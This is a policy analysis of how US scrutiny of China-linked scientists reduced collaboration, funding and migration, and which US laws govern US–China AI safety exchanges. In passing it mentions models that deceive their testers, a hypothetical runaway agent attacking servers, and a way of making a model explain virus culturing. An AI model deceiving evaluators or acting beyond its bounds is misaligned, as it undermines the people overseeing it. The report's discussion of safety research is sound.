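Scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year than expected from the comparison group. Their total funding fell by 10.8 per cent, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The smaller fall in the total suggests that other funders made up part of the loss.

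The data cover only grants awarded, so the fall could mean that scientists stopped applying or that reviewers rejected their applications. There is some evidence for both. Senior scientists lost the most money in this study and were also among the most likely to tell Xie and colleagues that they might avoid federal grants, which suggests that they stopped applying.

An experiment suggests that some proposals for collaboration with China may be rejected because of the country involved. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) asked American policymakers and scientists to assess research proposals that were identical except that a key collaborator worked in either China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the proposal when the collaborator worked in China. They moved from unconditional approval towards support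 with stricter conditions, and Asian scientists did so as much as others. Since only the country differed, it must have caused the change. The experiment does not show whether participants were worried about security, the law or their own reputations, and supporting a proposal in an experiment is not the same as funding it.

### Papers not written

Joint work between the two countries stopped growing at about the time the prosecutions began. China had been the most important foreign partner of American life scientists since 2013, but its share of their papers began to fall after 2019, according to Jia and colleagues. Joint research in technologies that governments regard as critical also peaked in 2019, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The United States nevertheless remained China's largest research partner.

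The fall is easier to interpret when compared with Europe's figures. Aghion and colleagues credited each paper to countries in proportion to their share of its authors. On that measure, collaboration with Americans fell from 3.5 per cent of Chinese authors' publications in 2017 to 2.4 per cent in 2021, a drop of almost a third, while collaboration with Europeans stayed at 2.4 per cent. In the most cited journals, the American share fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

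Scientists who lose collaborators in China may find others elsewhere, so a fall in joint papers may not reduce their total output. To measure the loss to American science, Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 life scientists who had co-authors in China with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors only in other countries. They treated 2019 as the first affected year because the NIH director had written to universities about foreign influence in August 2018.

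The scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 per cent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison predicted. They had each averaged almost six a year, so this amounts to roughly one fewer paper every eight years. Citations to their biomedical papers fell by 10.1 per cent, which is more serious because it suggests that they kept publishing but did less influential work.

The fall in citations may have another cause. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China began citing American papers less after 2016, relative to British ones. American scientists with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China, so they would have lost more citations even if their work was as good as before. Jia and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their finding held when they used journal rankings instead of citations.

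In twelve interviews that helped explain the decline, scientists described losing NIH money, losing access to Chinese students and collaborators, and becoming less willing to start new projects with China. Several had moved to other topics and became somewhat less productive as a result. Li and colleagues looked for changes of topic on a larger scale by checking whether scientists had begun citing a different mix of journals, and found that those with Chinese co-authors changed subject more than the comparison group did. Gang Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

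Among scientists who changed research subject, those with Chinese co-authors lost no more federal funding than the comparison group, which suggests that the change protected some of them. But it gave no significant protection to Asian or early-career scientists, and in the fields with the most departures it was associated with even larger losses. Scientists who were able to change subject may already have had better laboratories or connections, so the change may not be what saved their grants. Paper counts don't capture the loss when a physicist gives up a promising line of work for a safer one, because the physicist still publishes.

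Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on Europeans. After 2018, annual citations to the first group's papers fell by about 6 per cent relative to the second group's. The first group's output in top journals fell by 9 per cent, but its total number of papers fell by only about 1 per cent.

The Chinese researchers' chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 24.5 per cent. They kept their long-standing American partners and replaced the others with researchers outside the United States, who had weaker publication records on average. Citations from other Chinese researchers fell too, so the decline in citations was not simply due to American readers ignoring Chinese work.

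Aghion and colleagues estimate from these results that, without the American measures, researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the harm per lost American co-author among the most dependent researchers to all researchers in China. Less dependent researchers may have found it easier to replace an American. In 2024, Moxin Li and Yang Wang used a similar method and found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

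### People who left and people who never came

In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 61 per cent of respondents had thought about leaving the United States, but very few did. About 87 per cent of Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that very few established scientists have returned to China compared with the number who remain.

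The number of Chinese-origin scientists moving back to China is rising. Researchers counted these moves by tracing the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the yearly number was four to five times the 2005–2010 average for junior scientists and three to four times the average for experienced ones. In 2021 it reached five to six times the average, except in the life sciences.

Xie and colleagues see an acceleration after the China Initiative began. These rounded figures do not clearly show one for junior scientists, because a straight line from the baseline to 2018 would have reached about 5.5 by 2021 anyway. The evidence for an acceleration is stronger among experienced scientists, whose numbers seem to have risen faster than before. This part of the study has no comparison group, such as Indian scientists returning to India, so it cannot separate the effect of American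 pressure from that of better jobs in China.

Students who never came to the United States may be a larger loss. Flynn and colleagues collected the online CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates around the world between 2008 and 2019. From 2016, students with Chinese names became 15 per cent less likely, relative to other students, to choose an American university. The fall was steeper among graduates of the best universities. Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4 per cent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

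One estimate is that at least 5,760 Chinese students stayed away from the United States between 2016 and 2019. The figure is rough because it relies on CVs that people chose to post, and those people publish more than average.

In the study by Li and colleagues, 8 per cent of the 6,926 scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, against 5 per cent of the comparison group, a difference of roughly 200 people. Before 2019 the two groups had stopped at the same rate. Asian scientists made up 56 per cent of the group with Chinese co-authors but 64 per cent of those who stopped. Publication records cannot show whether the scientists who stopped retired early, moved to companies or went abroad.

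Flynn and colleagues also found that US-based researchers with Chinese names became 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing, and that those who continued wrote about 8 per cent fewer papers. That percentage drop is much larger than the 2.1 per cent among life scientists, but the loss per person is again about one paper a decade, because the average researcher here published only about one paper a year. Flynn and colleagues' total of 92,197 missing papers is too high because it treats every paper as having a single author.

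### Did American measures cause the fall?

Most of the studies try to answer this by choosing a comparison group that faced the same outside events.

| Study | Group studied | Comparison group | Effect begins | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with co-authors in China | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2019 | 2021 |
| Li and colleagues | US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | Similar US scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2019 | 2023 |
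| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers reliant on Americans | Chinese researchers reliant on Europeans | After 2018 | 2021 |
| Flynn and colleagues | Students and US researchers with Chinese names | Other students and US researchers | 2016 | 2019 |

The pandemic cannot explain the results of Flynn and colleagues, whose data end before it began. It is also unlikely to have caused the first signs of decline in other studies, which date from 2019. According to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), joint papers between China and the United States began to fall that year, and fell more than joint papers between China and the European Union. Jia and colleagues also found a decline beginning in 2019, with larger losses in fields that depended more on NIH money and had more Chinese collaboration.

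Results for 2020 and 2021 are harder to interpret because China closed its borders for longer than most countries. The closure would have disrupted an American's work with Beijing more than another American's work with Berlin, so comparing the two scientists does not remove its effect. Aghion and colleagues avoid much of this problem because both groups they compare worked in China under the same restrictions.

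Some of the fall in 2019 may have had an earlier cause, because research published that year had usually begun before the NIH letter or Sessions's speech. Aghion and colleagues reply that scientists could have abandoned projects close to completion, and that journals take only 17 weeks on average to review the papers they accept. That is possible, but the interviews and the figures on new co-authors suggest that people mainly avoided starting new projects, which would affect publications later.

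American visa policy is another possible explanation. Flynn and colleagues cite figures showing that refusals of Chinese student visas did not jump in 2016 relative to refusals for other foreigners. They also obtained application records from two universities. Chinese applications fell by about a third, relative to others, at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Students apply before visa decisions are made, so refusals cannot directly explain the difference. But two universities are a small sample, and students may avoid applying because they expect trouble with a visa. The other three studies cover the period after Trump's May 2020 restrictions on Chinese graduate students, and their comparisons do not isolate the effect of that order.

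China's growing attraction for scientists does not seem to explain where the missing students went, since they enrolled more often in Britain and other English-speaking countries but no more often in China. The share of Indian students who stayed in the United States after graduation did not fall similarly. For established scientists, China's attraction remains a serious alternative explanation. Professors with Chinese collaborators are more likely than their colleagues to receive good offers from Beijing, and those offers would have improved as Chinese universities grew richer, whatever the Justice Department did. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles to run an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending people like him home, but that is not evidence of why he left.

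Chinese policy could also have discouraged collaboration. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of broad American restrictions on science, acknowledges that political controls and strict data rules in China make foreign researchers hesitate. The American studies cannot separate the effects of Chinese and American policy, because Chinese policy affects scientists with Chinese partners but not those with German partners. In the study by Aghion and colleagues, Chinese rules that apply to all foreigners affect both groups, so only a Chinese policy aimed at Americans would distort the comparison. Their design therefore gives the strongest evidence that something particular to the United States drove the fall in collaboration. Its weakness is that the two groups followed similar trends before 2018 only after statistical adjustment for differences in field, seniority and productivity.

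Identifying which American measure was responsible is harder still. The NIH letter and the China Initiative came within three months of each other, so any effect on scientists with Chinese partners after 2018 could reflect both. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean every restriction on scientific collaboration that the Trump administration introduced in 2018. Jia and colleagues attribute their results to NIH, but the China Initiative prosecutions ran throughout the same period.

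Flynn and colleagues' results suggest an earlier and broader cause. The decline they found began in 2016, during a presidential campaign in which Trump called China an enemy, so the China Initiative cannot have started it. Researchers with Chinese names but no Chinese co-authors, grants, former addresses or citations of Chinese work lost about as much output as those with such ties. If people had been responding only to their legal risk, those with ties should have lost much more output. Flynn and colleagues conclude that scientists were reacting to perceived hostility as well as to formal rules.

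That finding also affects how to interpret the other American studies. If scientists of Chinese descent withdrew even without partners in China, the measures affected some members of the comparison groups too. The gap between the groups would then understate the total harm, although it could still measure the additional harm of having a partner in China. In the NIH study, about 9,000 of the 78,086 scientists in the comparison group were Asian.

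American policy and hostility together therefore probably reduced collaboration, and the measures of 2018 probably made the decline worse. How much of the decline came from prosecutions is unknown. A more direct test would compare universities where agents had arrested a professor with similar universities where they had not. Evidence on whether collaboration recovered after the China Initiative ended in February 2022 would also help, but the data in three of the four studies stop before then.

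### The effect of the Wolf Amendment

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Wolf Amendment, and their designs would make that hard. They identify scientists with Chinese partners from papers published between roughly 2008 and 2014, and Wolf's ban took effect midway through that period, in April 2011. An astronomer who gave up Chinese co-authors because of the ban might therefore be missing from the group whose later losses the studies measured.

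The House Select Committee's count of papers that acknowledged NASA shows that collaboration continued, but not how much more there would have been without the ban. A study could estimate this by comparing astronomers who depended on NASA with astronomers who depended on the National Science Foundation, before and after April 2011. The two groups study similar things and faced the same politics, but until 2026 only the NASA group faced a ban. Many astronomers hold grants from both agencies, which would make the comparison less clear. The study would also need to count papers by US–China teams that added an author from a third country after 2011, since they could have done so to satisfy NASA.

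### Computing and AI

The main estimates in these studies do not isolate AI. The nearest category is computing, usually combined with engineering, and it shows some of the clearest signs of withdrawal. Xie and colleagues found that faculty in engineering and computer science were much more likely than others to say they might avoid federal grants. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for fear of conducting research, which suggests that fear was the reason. Li and colleagues found that the scientists who stopped publishing came disproportionately from fields closely tied to US–China rivalry, including engineering and computing.

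In China, the damage was greatest in fields that Americans dominated, because good replacements for American collaborators were scarce. Aghion and colleagues found the largest falls in the number of papers in fields such as materials science, energy and chemical engineering. AI researchers in China have many strong colleagues at home, so they may have found it easier to replace American collaborators.

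These results may also apply poorly to AI companies. Li and colleagues included only scientists who had led or co-led a grant, and a researcher at a private laboratory usually has no federal grant to lose. Such a researcher would worry less about disclosure forms and more about an employer's rules or export controls. But if scientists with no ties to China withdrew because of general hostility, working for a company would not necessarily protect researchers from it.

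### The benefit nobody has weighed

The studies measure how much the restrictions harmed science, but none measures how much they improved security. Flynn and colleagues state that the harm has to be weighed against the security benefit. Without an estimate of that benefit, even a precise count of lost papers cannot show that the measures were a mistake.

Thorp, who edits the *Science* family of journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the programme had found too little illegal activity to justify its expense and the distress it caused. The editorial did not quantify this trade-off. The argument has some force for the academic cases, which seldom involved a secret. But preventing one theft of jet engine designs might be worth more than a great many papers, and if the programme deterred theft, prosecutors would have found less of it.

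Whether slower Chinese science is a benefit is partly a political choice. Aghion and colleagues treat it as a loss to everyone, so they conclude that the policy had no winners. A member of Congress who sees science as a contest between the two countries might disagree. Their figures suggest that about 50 per cent more Chinese than American output was exposed to the loss of joint work. But the China Initiative's stated purpose was to stop espionage, and a fall in citations to published research does not show that the policy protected any secrets.

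Chinese researchers who had relied on reading American papers published about as much as before, at least until 2019. Those who had relied on American co-authors did worse, especially if the American was usually the last-named author, who in most laboratory sciences is the senior scientist who provides guidance and resources. This group's papers in top journals fell by 23 per cent. They probably lost advice, equipment and practical skills that they could not get from published articles.

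Security officials worry about this kind of know-how, so the contact that makes a collaboration productive can also make it risky. Most of the know-how concerns basic research with no military use, but some may have military uses. Funding agencies are better placed than economists to find out how much does, because they hold the case files. NIH could review the cases in which it found a serious violation and record what reached China that the scientist would not have published anyway.

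## Which American laws reach an AI safety exchange

People can pass on know-how at an AI safety workshop as easily as in a chemistry laboratory, but no equivalent of the Wolf Amendment exists for AI. The amendment names two agencies, NASA and OSTP, and no field of research, so it applies to AI work only when NASA pays for the work or OSTP takes part in it. It does not stop a professor with foundation money or an engineer at an AI company from discussing model testing with a colleague in Beijing. Other laws do apply to them, and the strictest carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

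### Kratsios and the science minister

On 1 September 2026 OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, held a bilateral meeting with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, and told reporters that it had been "great", according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. John Holdren had got into trouble for much the same thing in 2011. Kratsios and Yin were in North Carolina for a meeting of ministers from the G20 group of large economies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) names OSTP as one of the meeting's two hosts. The rider did not affect the G20 meeting, which was multilateral, but the GAO had concluded in 2011 that the ban covered any bilateral coordination with China on which OSTP spent money.

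OSTP could have justified the meeting either by certifying it to Congress at least 30 days ahead or by relying on Virginia Seitz's opinion that Congress may not choose the president's negotiators. The press account mentions neither. This is only weak evidence that OSTP didn't certify the meeting, because the clause requires it to notify two committees and the FBI but not the public.

### Who speaks for Washington on AI

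The formal AI dialogue between the two governments mostly avoids this problem, because the Treasury leads it. Trump and Xi agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* described them as the first official dialogue on AI under Trump, though Biden's officials held working-level talks in Geneva in 2024. A senior official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were "the point guys on China".

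Bessent and Greer met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they discussed AI as well as trade, and does not name anyone from OSTP. A source quoted in The Indian Express' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* said Kratsios and Yin might take part. The rider mentions neither the Treasury nor the trade representative's office, so Bessent and Greer did not need certification. OSTP would have needed it to join them, at least as the GAO interprets the rider.

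At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments formalized the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue, according to their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent's team had proposed it in New York for incidents that could threaten national security, according to Newsday's *Bessent* (2026).

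On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither article reports whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according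 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Could OSTP join the dialogue?

Seitz's opinion would cover Kratsios if he negotiated with Chinese officials himself, but it is harder to apply to technical work. If the two governments agreed on a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, an OSTP project in which American and Chinese engineers tried the method would look more like carrying out an agreement than negotiating one. Seitz accepted that Congress could refuse to fund such work.

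OSTP would then have to certify that the project posed no risk. In a memo this spring, its director, Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). He has also accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying an Anthropic model. If he believes this, he would struggle to certify open-ended talks about how frontier models work.

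Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two sides would probably use the incident channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OSTP cannot give Congress 30 days' notice of an accident. It might try to certify the whole channel in advance, but a certification must describe the agenda, the participants and the time, which nobody knows before an accident. OSTP could again argue that a warning between governments is diplomacy, but it would be simpler to let another agency run the channel.

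As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the US–China AI exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions. In the United States this would mean the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. It is part of the Commerce Department, which the Wolf Amendment does not bind.

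The department must include its staff's official trips to China in its quarterly travel reports to Congress (House Select Committee on China, *House Passes Select Committee National Security Wins in Funding Legislation*, 2026). A testing expert's flight to Shenzhen for the dialogue would therefore appear in the next report. The expert needs no certification to make the trip, and the reporting requirement does not cover a video call or a meeting in New York. But members of Congress who dislike the dialogue could use the report to find out who took part.

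### What export controls leave alone

Export controls are the most serious legal risk for private participants, but they exempt most of what a safety researcher would want to discuss. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and *technology*. Technology broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A researcher can export it by emailing it to Beijing or explaining it over dinner in Singapore.

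A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The bureau can also impose a civil penalty of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving intent. Its budget for fiscal 2026 rose by $44 million to $235 million, according to the House Select Committee on China, which wanted the money for enforcement.

The first exemption is for published information. Unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once a researcher makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, apart from a special rule for some encryption software. Posting a paper online or presenting it at a conference that interested members of the public can attend is enough. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if she intends to publish it openly. A talk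 at an invitation-only workshop does not count as publication, but the speaker may repeat what she has already published.

*Fundamental research* has its own exemption. The term covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that arise during such research are exempt even before publication, provided they are intended to be published. A university team could therefore give a partner in Shanghai its early findings on how models deceive their testers.

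Researchers may lose this exemption for their findings if they study an AI company's unreleased model under a contract that lets the company stop them from publishing. A short review to remove the company's own secrets does not normally have that effect. The exemption covers only the findings, not controlled technology supplied for the research. A team that receives the company's confidential source code cannot send it to Shanghai just because the team plans to publish what it learns.

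These exemptions work well for ordinary science, where publication is the aim, but badly for some AI safety work. A researcher who finds an easy way to make a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus might want to warn a few trusted people at each laboratory, including the Chinese ones. She may need a licence to share the method privately, as a responsible person would, even though the export rules would not apply if she posted it for everyone to read.

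### Chinese colleagues in America

A *deemed export* occurs when an American releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

A Chinese doctoral student in Berkeley may therefore read published papers and hear anything that her colleagues could lawfully send to China. Problems arise if a company shows her confidential source code that would need a licence for export to China. NASA's version of the Wolf Amendment depends on where a person works, so it does not cover her if she belongs only to an American university, but the deemed-export rule depends on citizenship and residence, regardless of affiliation. An organiser who checks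 only affiliation, or only citizenship and residence, will misjudge some participants.

### When the partner is on the Entity List

The Commerce Department's list of sensitive technologies does not cover most unpublished information about AI safety. Export regulations still apply to this information, but an American can usually send it to China without a licence. But exporters need a licence to send anything the regulations cover, however ordinary, to most Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

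The Commerce Department's Entity List includes several obvious partners for an AI safety exchange. Commerce added the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in 2019, and Zhipu AI in January 2025. Zhipu had signed international safety commitments in Seoul the year before. In March 2025 Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a 2024 meeting where Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits on dangerous AI systems. The list also includes several universities with large engineering departments, such as Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

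Americans may still legally meet these listed organisations, because the licence requirement applies only to exports that the regulations cover. They may attend a conference at the Beijing Academy, listen to its researchers and present published work. But if an engineer from an American company answers a question after a talk by describing an unpublished technique for training a model, she may have exported technology to a listed organisation without a licence.

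In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. An organiser dealing with a subsidiary would need to check whether the suspension was also extended.

### Support that involves no export

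The regulations also restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign organisations, even if they transfer no controlled item. Without a licence, an American may not knowingly help with weapons of mass destruction or work for a foreign military intelligence service. The exemption for published information offers little protection here, because the service itself can be the offence. An American who advised a Chinese military intelligence unit on making its models more reliable could break the rule even if all the advice came from textbooks.

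Civilian intelligence services are a gap in this system. A 2018 law covered military intelligence services. In 2022 Congress passed a measure to strengthen the controls, but Commerce had not finalised the implementing rules by August 2026. In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026), Ron Wyden, John Cornyn and other members of Congress complained that foreign intelligence agencies could still legally hire American consultants and buy American AI technology.

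Closing this gap could affect policy dialogues. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large think tank in Beijing, takes part in talks with Western experts, many of whom believe it belongs to the Ministry of State Security. Attending a discussion with its scholars would be hard to describe as supporting an intelligence service, but writing a paid report for the institute on how American companies test their models would be easier to describe that way. The new rules will need to define support clearly, or cautious lawyers will tell their clients to avoid both.

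### The status of model weights

*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy of them can run the model and change it, including by removing its safeguards. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department created a specific export control for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It would have required a licence for nearly every destination but did not cover openly released weights.

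The control never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, and promised a replacement. Commerce's latest major AI rule, of 16 November 2026, concerns hardware. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres there. That could matter to an exchange that wants to run joint tests on computers in Singapore.

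Without the special control, closed model weights fall under the general export rules. They probably count as technology, so a licence would be needed to send them to a listed organisation, or to anyone for use in weapons or military intelligence. Commerce can also tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. It doesn't have to publish the letter, so visitors to a laboratory may not know every rule that applies to it.

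A company is much more likely to let Chinese researchers query a model over the internet than to give them its weights. Commerce has generally not treated access to software as an export if the user never receives a copy. But someone testing a model for safety may ask it many thousands of questions and keep the answers, which is also how a rival would copy the model through *distillation*, the training of one model on another's output. Officials have already accused Chinese companies of distillation, so both partners would want a written record of what the questions were for.

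Recent prosecutions give little guidance on exchanges like these. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to buyers in China. They allegedly used false documents and dummy servers to fool inspectors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Smuggling hardware on that scale has almost nothing in common with discussing evaluations, but the regulations do not distinguish commercial from scientific motives, and prosecutors pursued Anming Hu even though the sums in his case were small.

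### Personal data about Americans

A newer Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers of sensitive data about Americans to China and five other countries. It covers bulk data, with a threshold of 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for biometric data such as voice prints, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. It also covers certain data about government employees and sites in any amount.

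The rule applies to *covered persons*, including companies and universities in China and the people who work for them. Americans may not sell or license bulk data to them, and must meet strict security requirements to give them access through employment, investment or supply contracts. Wilful violations carry the same maximum penalties as export offences, 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties start from a similar level.

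Most AI safety discussions involve no such data, but tests based on real conversations might. For example, an American company studying how its medical chatbot handles suicidal users might have records of 12,000 of them. Selling those records to a laboratory in Hangzhou would be illegal, even without names. Licensing the chatbot itself could also be illegal if the company knew that users could make it repeat its training data, as in one of the rule's examples.

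The data rule targets commercial transactions, so it generally doesn't cover unpaid academic research. Swapping datasets is less clearly safe, since the Chinese data could count as payment. The rule also exempts work done under a federal grant or contract, as official business. Federal funding therefore makes a project safer under the data rule, but if it comes from NASA, it also increases the risk of violating the Wolf Amendment.

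### Speaking for a foreign government

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is one of two laws that require people to declare that they are working for foreign interests. It applies to anyone who acts in the United States at the order or request of a *foreign principal*, or under its direction or control, and engages in activities such as lobbying or public relations for it. A Chinese university or company can be a foreign principal, as can a government. Wilful failure to register carries up to five years in prison.

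The Act exempts scholarly and scientific work only if it does not become political activity. This limits AI safety researchers, who often want to change policy. An American who comes home from a workshop in Shanghai convinced that the two countries need a treaty is free to tell senators so, but she may have to register if her hosts asked her to do it on their behalf. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that such a request must be stronger than a general plea for support, which protects someone who only heard her hosts praise the idea.

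The second law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. A foreign government must be behind the request, but the activity need not be political, so collecting information for a ministry can be enough. The law has no exemption for scholars, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

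In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under these laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Bowman and Ginsburg (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, say that companies and nonprofits with foreign ties have wondered ever since whether a decade of heightened enforcement is over. It has continued in cases involving China. Axios reported that in May 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Beijing, prosecutors made public a case accusing the mayor of Arcadia, California, of working illegally for the Chinese government.

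The memo makes charges over a workshop unlikely in the near term, but it gives researchers no legal defence. The government can generally bring federal charges up to five years after an offence, so a favour done for a Chinese ministry in 2026 could still lead to an indictment in 2031 under a different attorney general. Civil enforcement continues in the meantime.

### The Logan Act

People who talk to foreign governments without authority are sometimes told they are breaking the Logan Act. Congress passed it in 1799 after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to France on his own initiative to try to prevent a war. The act forbids American citizens to communicate with a foreign government or its agents without authority if they intend to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

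Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. A defendant today would have a good chance of winning by arguing that the Act is too vague and punishes protected speech.

The Act does not apply to talks among private scholars who do not represent their governments. At a Track 1.5 meeting, where officials are present, an American might come closer than he expects to doing what its wording prohibits. Curi and Caputo report that the Trump administration has flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow AI development. If the head of an American laboratory privately urged a Chinese minister to offer a joint slowdown, hoping that Trump would then find it hard to refuse, a critic could say that he meant to defeat American policy. Nobody is likely to prosecute him, but a member of Congress could accuse him in a public letter,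 and his company would have to deal with that even if the accusation had no legal merit.

### Conditions on grants

University researchers also have to comply with the terms of their grants, which is the largest legal difference between them and company laboratories without federal awards. For academics in AI, the National Science Foundation's ban on work with restricted Chinese institutions probably matters more than anything NASA does, because the foundation is a major funder of computer science and NASA is not. A 2022 law also requires agencies to exclude members of talent programmes they consider malign.

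The budget office's proposed rule would apply similar limits across the government, but a law blocks it until 11 December 2026. Until then, a professor whose grant comes from an agency without such terms may still work with most Chinese universities if she discloses the work. The usual penalty for breaking a grant condition is losing or repaying the money. If she lies about it, she could face fraud and false statement charges, as Hu and Tao did.

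### What is risky to share

The risk depends mostly on what a researcher shares and with whom. The table covers only export licences, so a grant condition or an employer may still forbid something it lists as needing no licence.

| Content | Unlisted Chinese partner | Partner on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety methods and open weights | No licence | No licence |
| Fundamental research results awaiting publication | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
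| A company's confidential test results | Usually no licence | Licence needed if they count as technology |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Depends on the subject and on whether answers are included | Licence probably needed unless published |
| Closed model weights | No rule specific to weights, but limits on use apply | Licence almost certainly needed |

Sharing published safety methods carries very little legal risk. A researcher may explain a published technique for detecting deception in models to anyone, including someone at Beihang University. She may also answer questions about it, as long as her answers do not include confidential technology.

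Unpublished evaluation results vary more than any other kind of content. A listener learns very little about how to build anything from "Our model refused 94 per cent of harmful requests", and the figure probably does not count as technology. A report explaining why the model failed on the other 6 per cent, and which change to its training fixed the problem, is much closer to know-how. Companies often put the score and the explanation in one document, and could reduce the risk considerably by separating them.

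Test sets for dangerous capabilities need the most careful review. They measure whether a model can help someone do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The questions may be harmless on their own, but the answer key may contain instructions that experts wrote for the test, and the Commerce Department controls technology for producing many dangerous pathogens and chemicals. Sending such instructions to China can require a licence even if the recipient is an ordinary university. Nuclear questions fall partly under separate Energy Department rules, and information about nuclear weapon design can be classified even if its author never worked for the government.

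The Commerce Department controls some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, but it makes an exception for information exchanged to fix a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The recipient must be responsible for the repair or for coordinating it. An American laboratory could therefore tell a Chinese company that a runaway agent was attacking the company's servers and explain how to stop it. The exception would not cover a general library of attack methods that the same company wanted for testing its own models.

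Closed weights come last because a company cannot take back a leaked copy of its model, though it can replace a leaked test. An employee who passed the weights to China without permission could also face charges of stealing trade secrets, and of economic espionage if she meant to benefit the Chinese government. No safety exchange needs closed weights, because partners who want to study a model's internal workings together can use one whose weights are already public.

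### Bills that would go further

The closest AI equivalent of the Wolf Amendment is a bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced on 29 January 2025. The bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations.

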